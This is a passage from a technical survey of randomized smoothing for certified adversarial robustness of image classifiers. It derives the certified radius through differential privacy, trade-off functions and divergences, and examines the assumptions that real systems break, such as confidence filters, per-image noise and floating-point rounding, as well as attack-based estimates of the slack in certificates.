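Cohen and colleagues dropped the privacy framing because their proof did not need it, but the definition of differential privacy is enough to prove the same radius. In the running example (σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1), exact accounting and a better choice of event raise the certified radius from PixelDP's 0.195 to 0.641, the value Cohen and colleagues obtained.

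### The exact privacy curve

Let P be the distribution of noisy images around x and Q the distribution around x + δ. Differential privacy requires P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + γ for every set S of noisy images. So for a given ε, the smallest valid γ is the maximum of P(S) − e^ε Q(S) over all S. The maximizing S is the set of images whose density under P is more than e^ε times their density under Q.

With Gaussian noise, that set is a half-space. As before, let t be the position of a noisy image along δ, measured from x in units of σ. The logarithm of P's density over Q's is μ²/2 − μt, which exceeds ε when t is below μ/2 − ε/μ. This half-space has probability Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) under P. Under Q, t has mean μ, so the same half-space has probability Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ). The smallest valid γ is

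γ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Balle and Wang proved that Gaussian noise is (ε, γ)-differentially private if and only if γ is at least this large. The formula holds for every ε ≥ 0, while the classical calibration works only up to ε = 1. They also proved that γ(ε) increases with μ, so the curve for the longest perturbation an attacker may use is also a valid bound for shorter ones.

Using this curve in the robustness condition of Lecuyer and colleagues, p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + (1 + e^ε)γ, raises the radius for the running example from 0.39σ to 1.05σ, or 0.524. The best choice is ε = 0, which gives the total variation radius. A larger ε lowers γ but increases the factor e^(2ε) on p_B. At a distance of 1.05σ, raising ε from 0 to 0.5 reduces γ from 0.40 to 0.26 but increases the right-hand side of the condition from 0.900 to 0.955.

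### The event "not class A"

PixelDP bounds the top class by applying the privacy inequality to the event "f returns class A". This gives a share at x + δ of at least (p_A − γ)/e^ε. The inequality holds for every event, so it also holds for "f returns some other class", which has probability 1 − p_A at x. At x + δ, that probability is at most e^ε(1 − p_A) + γ, and class A therefore keeps a share of at least

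1 − e^ε(1 − p_A) − γ(ε).

At a distance of 0.641, where μ = 1.2816, the two lower bounds on class A's share are:

| ε | γ(ε) | From "class A" | From "not class A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.478 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.334 | 0.486 |
| 0.82 | 0.273 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.245 | 0.495 |
| 1.5 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 0.411 |

The last column gives a stronger bound than the column before it because e^ε multiplies a share of only 0.1 instead of dividing a number above one half. The bound from "not class A" peaks at exactly 0.5, so class A cannot lose its majority at any shorter distance, and the certified radius is 1.28σ.

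The bound's maximum over ε is exact for any p_A above one half. It occurs at ε = μΦ⁻¹(p_A) − μ²/2, where the bound equals Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ), the same lower bound that Cohen and colleagues derived. At this ε, the set that determines γ is the half-space t > Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is where their worst-case classifier returns the other class. The privacy inequality is an equality for that classifier, so the bound cannot be improved.

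Both changes are necessary, since the exact curve alone gives 0.524 and the new event alone 0.271.

With more than two classes, the certifier also has to choose ε separately for each class. Suppose p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and several other classes share the rest. The full formula then gives a radius of 0.767σ. At that distance, the runner-up's upper bound is lowest at ε = 0.69. The top class's lower bound is highest at ε = 0.10, where "class A", PixelDP's original event, is the better event to use. Both bounds then equal 0.304. PixelDP's single condition uses the same ε for both classes and fixes the event in advance.

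### Trade-off functions

A different definition of privacy avoids the awkward search over values of ε and over events. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses one function to describe fully how hard it is to tell two distributions apart. For each false-alarm rate α, this trade-off function gives the smallest miss rate that any test between them can achieve. A higher function means the distributions are harder to tell apart, and so there is more privacy.

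A procedure is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, its trade-off function is at least as high as a stated trade-off function f. This f is unrelated to the base classifier. According to *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), earlier researchers had already connected privacy with hypothesis testing. The new step in f-differential privacy was to use the trade-off function itself as the guarantee, in place of one or two numbers.

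For two Gaussians whose centres are μ standard deviations apart, the best test is a cutoff along the line between them, and the trade-off function is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

*Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (2020) derives this function directly from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. A procedure is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling its outputs apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1). At μ = 1, a test with a 10% false-alarm rate misses at least 61.1% of the time, which matches the Neyman–Pearson bound on class A's share.

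Each pair (ε, γ) on the exact curve corresponds to two straight lines that touch G_μ from below, 1 − γ − e^ε α and (1 − γ − α)/e^ε. With α = 1 − p_A, these are the two lower bounds in the table above. PixelDP used the line that touches G_μ at a high false-alarm rate, but the relevant point in the example is α = 0.1. The lines for all ε together determine the trade-off function G_μ, so it contains the same information as the exact privacy curve.

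### A proof from the trade-off function

Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, used this definition to return smoothing to differential privacy. Lecuyer, the first author of the PixelDP paper, was part of the team. Their proof of the radius is short:

1. Adding noise of standard deviation σ to the image is μ-Gaussian differentially private for perturbations of length μσ. The class that f returns depends only on the noisy image, so by post-processing the same limit applies to the votes.
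2. Treat any answer other than class A as a sign that the image has moved. The false-alarm rate is at most 1 − p_A. The miss rate is class A's share at x + δ, which is therefore at least G_μ(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ).
3. Treat a vote for one particular rival as the sign instead. The false-alarm rate is at most p_B, so the miss rate is at least G_μ(p_B). The rival's share at x + δ is 1 minus the miss rate, which is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + μ).
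4. Class A stays ahead while its lower bound exceeds the rival's upper bound. Solving for ‖δ‖ = μσ gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The events "not class A" and "the rival" are automatically the right ones to use, and the argument doesn't involve ε. A test may also return a probability between 0 and 1, so the argument covers averaged scores as well as votes. Lyu and colleagues state the guarantee for perturbations up to and including R. However, a half-space classifier ties at exactly R, so the guarantee holds only below R, as in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

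Steps 2 and 3 work for any trade-off function. If f-differential privacy holds with a function other than G_μ, the certifier uses that function instead and solves the resulting inequality, numerically if necessary.

### Several noisy looks at one input

So far, privacy theory has only given a new proof of a known formula. Lyu and colleagues returned to privacy theory because researchers in that field had worked out how guarantees combine when a procedure uses the same data several times.

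Suppose a classifier takes k noisy copies of an image, with noise levels σ₁ to σ_k, and bases one answer on all of them. A perturbation of length r shifts copy i by r/σᵢ in units of its own noise. The copies together form one long Gaussian vector, and by Pythagoras its total shift is r√(Σ 1/σᵢ²). The radius formula therefore holds with σ replaced by

1/√(Σ 1/σᵢ²).

For example, two copies with noise levels 0.625 and 0.833 are equivalent to one copy at 0.5, since the reciprocals of the noise levels satisfy 1.6² + 1.2² = 2². If a classifier that uses both copies returns the top class 90% of the time, its certified radius is 0.641. Splitting the noise this way loses nothing, because averaging the two copies with weights 0.64 and 0.36 gives one copy with noise level 0.5.

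The formula also holds when later steps depend on earlier ones. A network can use the first noisy copy to choose what the second one measures, as long as, for every possible first copy, a perturbation of length r shifts the second measurement by at most r/σ₂ in units of its noise. Given the first copy, detecting the perturbation from the second is then never easier than telling apart two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are r/σ₂ apart, so choosing the measurement adaptively cannot help an observer detect it. Dong, Roth and Su proved this in general, and Lyu and colleagues point out that adaptivity therefore does not reduce the certified radius.

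One two-step classifier is designed for attackers who may change every pixel by a small amount. A network uses a first noisy copy of the image to give each pixel a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much that pixel matters for the task. The second copy is the weighted image with noise added. If the weights are 1 on a quarter of the pixels and 0 elsewhere, an attacker limited to the same small change per pixel can move the weighted image only half as far in L2 distance as the original, so half the noise gives the same guarantee. The final classifier takes a weighted average of both copies.

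On ImageNet, the largest gain in certified accuracy over ordinary smoothing was 1.6 percentage points, from 48.9% to 50.5%, at σ = 0.5 and changes of up to 0.001 per value, about a quarter of one brightness level. Gains were much larger when most of the image was irrelevant to the task. For deciding whether a face has its mouth slightly open, certified accuracy against changes of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. Certifying one small image took about 26 seconds instead of 12.

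The weighting does not help against an L2 attacker, who can put the whole perturbation on the pixels with weight 1. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive steps in another way that does apply to L2. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. At each step, their method nudges the unfinished image towards the real input and adds fresh noise, so each step gives another noisy observation of the input.

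The noise in a step can depend on earlier results, so a privacy filter keeps a running budget and stops the nudging before the squared shifts add up to more than (r/σ)². The usual formula with the total σ then gives the L2 radius. On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 1.5, a version that voted five times per run had 46.8% certified accuracy at radius 0. An earlier method that removes the noise in a single step had 38.4%. DensePure, which also denoises in many steps and votes, had 45.6%, a difference of only three images from the five-vote version. At σ = 1.0 the single-step method was ahead, with 62.0% against 60.4%.

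The printed algorithm sets each pixel's starting budget to 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². These are equal only at σ = 1. At σ = 1.5, a program that follows the printed algorithm could use more information about the input than its certificate allows.

### Hockey-stick divergences

In statistics, the exact privacy curve is called the hockey-stick divergence of order e^ε, after the bent line that defines it. It is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε Q(S). *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) uses both names for this quantity.

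Hockey-stick divergences, total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are all f-divergences, which average a convex function of the likelihood ratio. The Rényi divergence of each order is a simple transformation of an f-divergence, though not one itself. Rose and Oprea show that any f-divergence is a weighted sum of hockey-stick divergences over all orders. The full set of hockey-stick divergences therefore determines all the others, while any other divergence reduces the set to one number.

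In 2020 Dvijotham and colleagues built a general certification method from f-divergences. In Rose and Oprea's restatement, the certifier first bounds one or more divergences between the noise distributions centered at x and x + δ. It then considers every way the votes at x + δ could split between the top class, the runner-up and all the others. It keeps only the splits whose divergences from the split at x are within those bounds, and certifies the prediction if the top class leads in all of them. With one Rényi divergence as the bound, this is the argument of Li and colleagues.

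Dvijotham and colleagues proved that bounds on the hockey-stick divergences of every order give the best certificate possible from p_A and p_B. This holds for any noise, not only Gaussian noise. Just two of the orders matter for a given image, one for the top class and one for the runner-up. In the running example both are e^0.82, or 2.27, and the guaranteed lead at distance 0.641 is

(1 − 0.227 − 0.273) − (0.227 + 0.273) = 0.

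The two brackets are the lower bound on the top class and the upper bound on the runner-up from the privacy argument. Rose and Oprea's version of the theorem requires the top class's order to be at least as large as the runner-up's, but this inequality should be reversed. With p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the best orders are 0.90 for the top class and 1.99 for the runner-up. The printed requirement would reduce the radius from 0.767σ to 0.67σ.

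A hockey-stick divergence, unlike a Rényi divergence, depends on only one event. At the right order, the worst classifier changes its answer on exactly that event, so dividing the noisy images into classes does not reduce the divergence.

Rose and Oprea defend against attackers who alter both training and test images by having thousands of networks vote, each trained on its own noisy subsample. Each subsample contributes a pair of ordinary Gaussians, and the distance between them depends on how many altered images the subsample contains. The bound for the whole procedure is the average of these pairs' hockey-stick divergences. This bound is valid but can be loose, because it equals the divergence for an observer who knows which subsample was drawn. In distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training set altered. An earlier defence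 that added noise but did not subsample certified almost no images when more than 0.5% of the training set was altered.

Their framework makes assumptions about the noise added to the data. In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) address the same threat with private training algorithms, and use the same curve under the name it has in differential privacy. Rose and Oprea rederive one of their results using divergences.

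### Every radius for the running example

The following table collects the radii proved from σ, p_A and p_B alone, for σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1:

| Argument | Radius in units of σ | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDP with the classical calibration | 0.39 | 0.195 |
| Lipschitz constant of 0.798/σ for each class | 0.50 | 0.251 |
| Classical calibration, event "not class A" | 0.54 | 0.271 |
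| Rényi divergence, each class bounded separately | 0.79 | 0.396 |
| PixelDP's condition with ε = 0 and γ = μ/2 | 0.80 | 0.400 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, reversed direction | 0.86 | 0.429 |
| Lipschitz constant of 0.399/σ for each class | 1.00 | 0.501 |
| Rényi divergence, best order | 1.03 | 0.516 |
| Total variation, or PixelDP's condition with the exact curve | 1.05 | 0.524 |
| Neyman–Pearson lemma | 1.28 | 0.641 |
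| Lipschitz bound on Φ⁻¹ of the vote share | 1.28 | 0.641 |
| Exact privacy curve, event "not class A" | 1.28 | 0.641 |
| Gaussian trade-off function | 1.28 | 0.641 |
| Hockey-stick divergences of all orders | 1.28 | 0.641 |

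## What the proof assumes, and cases where an assumption fails

All the proofs of the 0.641 radius describe the same idealised system. A real system can depart from it and still print a class and a radius that look normal. The proofs rely on five premises:

1. The system uses the same base classifier f and the same noise level σ at every image.
2. The attacker changes the image first, and the system then adds noise that the attacker cannot foresee.
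3. p_A and p_B are probabilities of fixed sets of noisy images under the full Gaussian distribution.
4. The numbers in the formula are true bounds on those probabilities, from below for p_A and from above for p_B.
5. The computer adds the noise and evaluates f exactly, as if it worked with real numbers.

### Processing before and after the noise

The theorem allows a system to process the noisy image in any way, as long as it applies the same rule for every x. The system can clip pixel values to [0, 1], run a denoising network, or make a random choice inside f, because each of these steps combined with the network is itself a base classifier. Khilji and colleagues prove this for random steps too, provided that the distribution of the random choice does not depend on x.

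Clipping the noise itself is unsafe because the limits on the noisy pixel values then depend on x. If a system clips the noise at ±3σ, about 400 values in each noisy copy of an ImageNet-sized input lie exactly 3σ from their original pixel values. A base classifier could use these values to recognise x and detect any change to those pixels, however small.

Processing an image before adding the noise can change the length of the perturbation. If a system doubles the contrast of each image and then adds noise at σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.32 becomes one of length 0.64, so the certified radius around the original image in the running example (p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1) is only 0.32. PixelDP handled such steps by bounding their sensitivity.

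### Timing, memory and estimates

The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who perturbs each noisy copy differently after the noise is added. For the classifier that returns the top class only inside a ball, the certified radius is 1.28σ and the true radius in 1,000 dimensions is 7.6σ. An attacker who could see each noisy copy and push it straight outwards would need about 0.9σ, less than either radius, to move half of the copies out of the ball.

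The base classifier's output must also not depend on earlier calls. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) describes a function that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterwards. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, a program would certify the first few images with the largest radius it can report, and later return the other class for the same images.

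Estimating p_A from samples introduces another kind of error. If the classifier assigns the same class to all 100 noisy copies of an image, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. The 99.9% confidence lower bound on p_A is 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.750 at σ = 0.5. The observed share exceeds p_A about half the time, so a program that used it directly would overstate the radius for about half of all images.

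### Discarding some of the noisy copies

The third premise fails when a system discards the noisy copies on which the network is unsure and puts the remaining vote shares into the standard formula. Khilji and colleagues' simplest example has one dimension, two classes and σ = 1. The network's confidence passes 0.9 only when the noisy input is below −1, where it returns class 0, or above 1, where it returns class 1. The system discards everything in between. At x = −0.1, class 0 gets 18.4% of all copies and class 1 gets 13.6%, so class 0 has 57.6% of the copies that remain. The formula gives a radius of 0.191 for a share of 0.576. But the two classes tie at 0 by symmetry, so the input 0.01 gets the other label, although it is only 0.11 away from x.

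The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to the average of one fixed function h, with values between 0 and 1, under two Gaussians. The share of class 0 among retained copies is divided by the probability that the system keeps a copy, which is 0.32 at x = −0.1. To write this share as a Gaussian average there, h would have to equal 1/0.32, or about 3.1, wherever the system keeps a copy and returns class 0. The proof fails because this value is above 1 and changes with x. A set with probability 57.6% under the Gaussian keeps at least 53.6% when the Gaussian moves by 0.1, but the retained share of class 0 falls from 57.6% to 50%.

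The fix is to use the joint probability that the system keeps a copy and returns a given class. The standard theorem applies because these are probabilities of fixed sets. The predicted class doesn't change, because dividing every class's joint probability by the same number preserves their order. In the example, the formula gives (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136))/2, or 0.1, which equals the distance to the tie.

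The program has to count the discarded copies in the denominator. This requires no extra runs of the network, but it can shrink the radius a lot. In the following table, 90% of the retained copies go to the top class and 10% to the runner-up, with σ = 0.5. Using only the retained shares would give a radius of 0.641 in every row.

| Copies kept | Top class, share of all copies | Runner-up, share of all copies | Valid radius |
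|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.641 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.380 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.246 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.181 |

Khilji and colleagues also prove that retained shares and σ alone cannot certify a positive radius that holds for every filter. Their proof uses a filter that keeps only two opposite tails of the Gaussian, and moves those tails further out. At σ = 0.5, an input with a 90 to 10 split is 0.167 from the tie if the tails begin 3σ from their midpoint, and about 0.054 from the tie if they begin at 10σ.

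### Filters that are safe

The standard formula does work with retained shares if the set of images the system keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, the system could keep only noisy images whose pixel values all lie between −1 and 2. Khilji and colleagues derive this result from a 2022 theorem by Gopi, Lee and Liu on distributions that fall off at least as sharply as a Gaussian.

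The variance of the retained copies helps explain the difference. When x moves a short distance, the average retained copy moves by that distance times the retained variance divided by σ². Inside a convex set the variance never exceeds σ², so the average moves no further than x does. In the one-dimensional example with two tails, the variance is about 2.5σ² when x is near 0, so a small step by x moves the average about 2.5 times as far, because one tail loses copies and the other gains them.

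A confidence filter will often keep separate regions for separate classes, with a gap of uncertain images between them. The formula can also fail when the retained set is connected. Khilji and colleagues construct an L-shaped set for which, at σ = 0.15, a move of 0.01 lowers a class from 52.7% to 49.9% of the retained copies, even though the move is just inside the radius that the formula gives.

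The divergence argument described earlier still holds for some non-convex sets. In one example, the retained set consists of two thin parallel bands, and the retained variance never exceeds σ². At a point 0.1σ from the tie, the joint probabilities give a certified radius of 0.041σ, and a bound based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0.095σ. The standard formula with retained shares gives 0.119σ, which is too large because it exceeds the distance to the tie.

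### A released filter

Khilji and colleagues found the error in the published code for AuditVotes, a system by Lai and colleagues. Its image classifier keeps a noisy copy only if the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. The published proof compares joint probabilities, but the theorem and the code use shares of the retained copies. Khilji and colleagues ran the released CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25 with 10,000 copies per image, and repeated the test on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 images in the same classes. The last three rows of the table give accuracies at radius 0.5.

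| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of copies kept | 49.34% | 35.11% |
| Reported, from retained shares | 60.07% | 44.14% |
| Certified, from joint probabilities | 32.02% | 17.52% |
| Certified without a filter | 39.17% | 23.95% |

The filter seemed to raise certified accuracy by about 20 percentage points, but with a valid certificate, certified accuracy fell. Khilji and colleagues compared nine confidence thresholds on this network and found that using no filter worked best. A network trained with the filter in mind might do better.

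They also searched for actual label changes. They picked 128 CIFAR-10.1 images without looking at the network's output and attacked the 107 that had a positive reported radius. For 12 images, they confirmed that the label changed inside the radius, using 250,000 fresh copies each of the original and perturbed images. The successful perturbations were between 86% and 99% as long as the radius. One image had a radius of at least 0.474, and "horse" led "deer" by 95 percentage points among its retained copies. At a distance of 0.467, "deer" led by 24 points. Twelve is a minimum for these 128 images, because the search could have missed others.

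### A separate noise level for each image

The proof assumes the same σ at x and at the attacker's image x + δ. Choosing σ separately for each image, so that images far from the decision boundary get more noise, breaks this assumption because the system would choose a new σ for x + δ. The proof would then have to compare two Gaussians of different widths. The squared terms in the likelihood ratio no longer cancel, and the worst-case region becomes the inside or outside of a ball instead of a half-space. In high dimensions the two Gaussians barely overlap. At σ = 0.5, the length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28 with a standard deviation of only 0.35, so a few percent less noise puts nearly all copies at lengths that the original noise rarely produces. For p_A = 0.9, *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* calculates that if σ falls below 97.3% of its original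 value (here, from 0.5 to 0.486), no certificate is possible, however close the two images are. For ImageNet the limit is 99.7%. The paper therefore rejects the results of several earlier methods that optimised σ for each test image and then used the ordinary formula. It also gives a valid certificate for a σ that varies very slowly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that this version avoids a flaw of earlier repairs, whose answers depended on the order in which images arrived, but hardly improves certified accuracy. The multi-step method of Lyu and colleagues can adapt to each image more freely.

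### Rounding in the last digits

Computers store numbers with limited digits and round the result of every operation. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that this rounding can make a computed radius extend slightly past the decision boundary. They tested linear classifiers, for which the radius should be exact. They moved the input towards the boundary by almost exactly the computed radius, then tried many neighbouring values that differed only in the last digits.

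On random linear classifiers, the attack changed the label inside the computed radius about half the time. Replacing the computed length of the perturbation with a guaranteed upper limit reduced the success rate to about 5%. The violations were usually tiny. One handwritten digit had a radius of 333.6087764918925, and the successful perturbation had a length of 333.6087764918924. Extreme inputs can cause much larger errors. For one linear classifier with input values in the billions, the error reached the order of 1,000. The proposed fix is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through every operation and reports the lower limit of the radius. With it, the attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

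Jin and colleagues also attacked smoothed classifiers that told handwritten 0s from 1s. At σ = 7, they reported success on 21.11% of the certified images with 100 noisy copies per vote and on 4.79% with 10,000. At σ = 1 and 10,000 copies, the rate was 0.05%, or one image in 2,115. These figures are weak evidence of a rounding problem. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them and point out that the attack tried up to 1,000 candidates per image and accepted a single majority vote as proof of a changed label. With that many attempts, some votes will change by chance. The drop with more copies also suggests sampling error, since extra copies don't reduce rounding error.

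### Rounding that reveals the original image

Voráček and Hein found a much larger failure, which affects the noisy copies instead of the last digits of the radius. Their base classifier takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result equals the original number. With exact arithmetic it would always return 1. On a computer, adding noise to 210/255 loses some of the noise's last digits, and the sums nearly always pass this test, while many other numbers fail it.

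At σ = 0.5, the function returned 1 on essentially all of 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, and the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.9. On noisy copies of 0 it returned 1 only 46% of the time, so the smoothed label there is 0. The two inputs are 0.82 apart, less than half the certified radius.

The proof relies on the overlap between the noise around x and the noise around x + δ, and rounding can almost eliminate that overlap for images. Voráček and Hein estimate that, for a typical CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1, they can find a second image that differs by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels in each value, and that a noisy copy of the first image has at most about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

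They used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Standard network layers are enough to build it. They warn that a company could fake a certificate by using such a component on a known test set and an ordinary network on everything else.

Rounding the noisy image to whole brightness levels before it reaches the network removes most of the trace, and the theorem allows this because the rounding happens after the noise is added. But errors remain near the rounding thresholds and in the program that generates the Gaussian noise. Voráček and Hein therefore skip the addition. They calculate the exact probability of each rounded noise value and draw from those probabilities with random integers, so the only remaining assumption is that fair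 coin tosses are available. For the one-line classifier, this procedure certifies 0.6, below the true distance of 0.82.

The repair barely changes certified accuracy for ordinary networks. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repaired and standard procedures gave one ResNet-110 certified accuracies that differed by at most 0.4 percentage points at any noise level or radius. Certifying an image took 9.82 seconds with the standard procedure, 9.87 seconds with the repaired one when the program reused the same noise for all images, and 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise for each. Voráček and Hein found no false certificates among the ordinary networks they tested, but they still recommend the exact procedure for images, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

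## How much slack the certificate leaves on trained networks

For an ordinary network that meets all the premises, the certified radius R is valid but usually smaller than the true radius. With two classes, the two are equal only for half-space classifiers, and no trained image network is a half-space classifier. Nobody can compute the true radius for a large network, so researchers estimate the slack by comparing the certificate, which bounds the true radius from below, with a successful attack, which bounds it from above.

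### The 2019 measurements

Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers, once for each noise level. They certified every hundredth image in the ImageNet validation set, 500 in total. Certifying each image with the usual 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001 took 110 seconds on one graphics card. Park and colleagues estimated that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

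| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of about 3.8σ, which is 0.95, 1.9 and 3.8 for the three networks. The summary table at the front of the 2019 paper lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, but the limit for that network is about 1.9. The detailed results give σ = 1.0.

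Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for the failure probability, which lowers the figures by about one percentage point for 500 images. Sampling error matters more, since the standard error with so few images is about two points.

### Three formulas on one network

Cohen and colleagues compared their formula with the two earlier ones on the same network with the same noise (σ = 0.25), so any difference comes from the formula. Their curves rank the bounds as the theory predicts, and the vote each formula requires explains the gaps between the curves.

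To certify a radius of 0.5, the formula of Cohen and colleagues requires a lower bound on p_A of at least 0.977, and 49% of the images are correctly classified and meet this requirement. The Rényi formula of Li and colleagues requires 0.993, so it allows fewer than a third as many noisy copies to be classified differently. PixelDP's formula certifies no images at this radius. When all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same class, the three formulas certify radii of 0.95, 0.81 and 0.14.

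### An attack beyond the radius

Cohen and colleagues then attacked the σ = 0.25 network to see how far the true radius extends beyond R. For each image that it classified correctly and that they could certify, this time with a failure probability of 0.01, they searched for a perturbation that changed the smoothed prediction. The search took 20 steps of length 0.1, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step and pulling the perturbation back whenever it left the allowed ball.

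Cohen and colleagues searched for errors near each image they tested and found one within 1.5 times the certified radius R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. For that 53%, the certified radius is at least half the distance to the nearest error. For the other 47%, either the nearest error is farther than 2R or the search missed it.

The search maximised the base network's average loss over the noisy copies, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker cares about a different quantity. Salman and colleagues explain that this search finds adversarial examples of the base network that survive noise. An attack on the smoothed classifier should average the scores before taking the logarithm.

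The order matters because the logarithm is very sensitive to scores near zero. Suppose there are two classes and the attacker has two candidate perturbations:

| | Score for the correct class | Average loss | Loss of the average score | Vote for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 on 90% of copies, 0.000001 on 10% | 1.84 | 0.62 | 90% |
| Second | 0.4 on every copy | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |

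The 2019 attack prefers the first perturbation, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An attack on the average score prefers the second, which changes it.

Salman and colleagues ran the corrected attack on the CIFAR-10 networks of Cohen and colleagues. With one noisy copy per step, it was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base network. Adding copies strengthened it up to 128, after which they saw no noticeable improvement. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack narrowed but did not close.

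They plot these results as curves, but another of their findings limits the gap. Their new, adversarially trained networks had a higher certified accuracy than the older networks had under attack. The older networks' accuracy under attack therefore lies between these two columns:

| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Older networks, certified | New networks, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
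| 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Given these attack results, the older networks' robust accuracy can therefore exceed their certified accuracy by at most 15 percentage points at radius 0.5 and 11 points at radius 2.0. The 11-point limit is larger than the certified accuracy at that radius, which is 7%.

### Attackers who see only the label

A much larger gap appears when the attacker cannot look inside the network. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against three attacks that use only the predicted label, on 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries per image. They smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15, and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

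Slack in the certificate can account for only a little of that factor. The third network has nearly the same design as the one Cohen and colleagues attacked, where a gradient-based search changed more than half of the predictions using perturbations no larger than 2R. Attacks that use only labels probably stop far from the nearest error.

Maho and colleagues also found that all three attacks did worse when the defender used fewer noisy copies per prediction, although the certificate gets smaller with fewer copies. Each attack looks for the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, and a vote over few copies is unreliable near it. The random defences of 2017 made attacks harder in a similar way, without moving the errors any further from the image. More noise did not help much, since the noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was no more robust to these attacks than the ordinary network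 at σ = 0.15 and had the same accuracy.

Maho and colleagues also point out that a vote over a finite number of copies is random near the boundary, so an attacker must go beyond it to succeed reliably. With 100 copies and a required success rate of 80%, the extra distance is only about a tenth of σ.

### The runner-up and the sample

Part of the slack comes from the certification program rather than the theorem. One cause is the shortcut p_B = 1 − p_A, which reduced the average radius by nearly a fifth in Voráček's CIFAR-10 measurement at σ = 1.

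Bounding the runner-up separately is harder with many classes. One safe method bounds every class at once and divides the failure probability by the number of classes, which leaves one millionth for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues reduced this penalty in 2025 by using the first 100 copies to sort the classes into groups. The top class and the runner-up get their own groups and most of the rest share one, which usually leaves three to five groups. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5, their method was a compromise between bounding every class and using the shortcut, each of which works better at some radii.

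Voráček's method divides the failure probability only in two. Despite a further objection from Delattre and colleagues that the error must be controlled over all the classes, this is enough if a separate sample has picked the top class, because only two bounds then need to hold.

Finite sampling reduces the certified radius slightly when the vote is moderate and more when it is nearly unanimous. In the running example, the reduction is only 1.4%. If 99,990 of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the program certifies a radius of 3.49σ, which is 6% less than the 3.72σ that a true share of 0.9999 would allow.

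Many images have certified radii close to the ceiling of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.9, the ImageNet network classified 57% of the images correctly and certified 29% at radius 1.5. So about half of the correctly classified images have radii of at least about four-fifths of the ceiling. Ten times as many copies would raise the ceiling only from 3.8σ to 4.3σ, so extra sampling cannot double these radii.

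### Curved decision regions

The rest of the slack comes from the shape of the regions of f, as in the slab and the ball, where the same vote went with a much larger true radius. Maho and colleagues borrow a formula from reliability engineering to show how curvature affects the vote. Suppose the boundary of f is βσ away from the image. The other class's share of the vote is then approximately

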